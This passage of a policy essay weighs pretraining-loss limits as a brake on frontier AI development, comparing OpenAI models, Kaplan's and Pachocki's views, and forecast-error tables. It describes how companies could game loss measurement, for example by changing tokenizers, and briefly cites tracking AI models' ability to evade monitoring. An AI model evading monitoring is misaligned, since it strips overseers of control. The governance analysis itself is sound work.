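The same table partly supports Pachocki. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than GPT-4o and scores ten points higher, so loss correctly orders these two models, which had no reasoning training. Loss also orders o1 and o3 correctly, although their losses are so close that reinforcement learning probably accounts for most of the difference in their scores. o1 and GPT-4o may have equal losses because they started from the same pretrained model. In that case, comparing them shows that post-training matters, but doesn't contradict the finding that loss tracks ability before post-training.

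A rough calculation suggests how much a limit on loss could miss. Between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, loss fell by 0.028 and the score rose by ten points. At that rate, the 15.5-point gain from GPT-4o to o1 would correspond to a fall in loss of about 0.043, or two years of progress at OpenAI's pace before 2026. Two models are far too few to establish the rate, but the gain from reasoning training was clearly not small.

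A company usually wants its model to do well on a benchmark, but a company close to a loss limit would want its model to look worse at predicting text. According to oaoage, Kaplan warns that changes to the training setup or the format of the evaluation can change the measured loss. Changing the tokenizer could be enough. A model with a loss of 0.76 per token would measure about 0.81 if its tokens were 6% longer, which would put it back above a limit of 0.80 without making it less capable. Measuring loss per byte of text would remove most of this problem. A company could also train its model on less of the kind of text used in the test, which would be harder to detect.

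Kaplan's third concern is that companies unable to improve pretraining would put their effort into reinforcement learning, which he says "may be a more dangerous path." How far they could get that way is uncertain. In Khatri and colleagues' formula, extra reinforcement learning brings diminishing gains for a given model and recipe. In the example above, the slow recipe gains only four points when its compute rises from 16,000 to 64,000 GPU-hours. A limit on pretraining would therefore slow companies down if they kept the same recipes, but recipes change, and some improvements raise the ceiling. According to oaoage, Kaplan describes the evidence for his view as preliminary and circumstantial.

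### What a limit on loss would catch

Past models show both the use and the weakness of such a limit. If OpenAI had agreed in 2023 not to go below a loss of 0.89, it could not have released GPT-4.5, but it could still have released o1 and o3, which are stronger models.

A limit of 0.85 would have had no effect on GPT-4.5 or GPT-5.2. It would have stopped OpenAI before its models reached 0.76, the loss at which they began to solve open math problems. So a limit on loss can catch a large advance in pretraining, whether from more compute or better methods. It would not catch advances from reinforcement learning, from letting a model write more before it answers, or from giving it better tools. It could also miss a model trained heavily on material about one dangerous subject, because the loss on ordinary code might hardly change.

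Poor forecasts of abilities make it hard to decide where to set the limit. Suppose a company wants to stop training before its models can break into well-defended networks. Its forecasters expect this ability to appear at a loss of 0.75, with a typical error of 0.05. If the errors follow a bell curve, a limit of 0.80 leaves a 16% chance that the ability will appear before the loss falls to the limit.

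That estimate assumes post-training stays the same. If better reinforcement learning makes the ability appear earlier, at an expected loss of 0.79, the chance that it appears before the limit rises to 42%.

| Limit | Ability expected at 0.75 | Ability expected at 0.79 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 16% | 42% |
| 0.84 | 4% | 16% |
| 0.89 | 0.3% | 2% |

To bring the risk back to 16%, the company would have to stop at 0.84, and it would have to know how much the new training had changed. With a more cautious limit, the company might give up useful models that never had the dangerous ability. The typical error of 0.05 equals more than two years of OpenAI's progress at its earlier pace, and with an error that large, no limit avoids both problems.

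A shared loss limit would also hold rival companies to different standards if each measured loss on its own code, since a loss of 0.80 on OpenAI's code isn't equivalent to 0.80 on Anthropic's. An outside organization could measure every model on the same secret text, but the companies' training data would still differ, so equal losses wouldn't guarantee equal abilities. Each company could more easily commit to limits measured on its own scale, as Pachocki suggests, but outsiders would then have to judge whether one company's limits were as strict as another's.

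Other measures could cover some of these gaps. *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) discusses limits on the compute that companies use to make AI more capable. Westover and Sheffield would count doubtful cases as capabilities work, so that companies couldn't avoid the limit by calling that work something else. Such a limit could include reinforcement learning, but it would miss a company that learned to do more with the same compute. A limit on loss could catch that improvement if it was in pretraining.

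Kaplan wants companies to track overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic also proposes reporting how well people oversee its AI agents and how it divides its compute, with outside evaluators working inside the company to check the figures. These measures are closer than loss to the dangers a limit is meant to prevent. But companies can forecast a model's loss before training it, while they can measure its capabilities directly only afterward.

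A company could therefore use loss to decide when to stop and test. Before crossing a limit, it could take its best pretrained model whose loss is still above the limit, give it as much reinforcement learning as a finished product would get, and test it for the dangerous ability with large token budgets. If the model came close to succeeding, the company would have reason not to continue, even though it had not yet crossed the limit. If the model failed completely, the company would still need to set the next limit close to this one, because the failure would be weak evidence about a model with a much lower loss.
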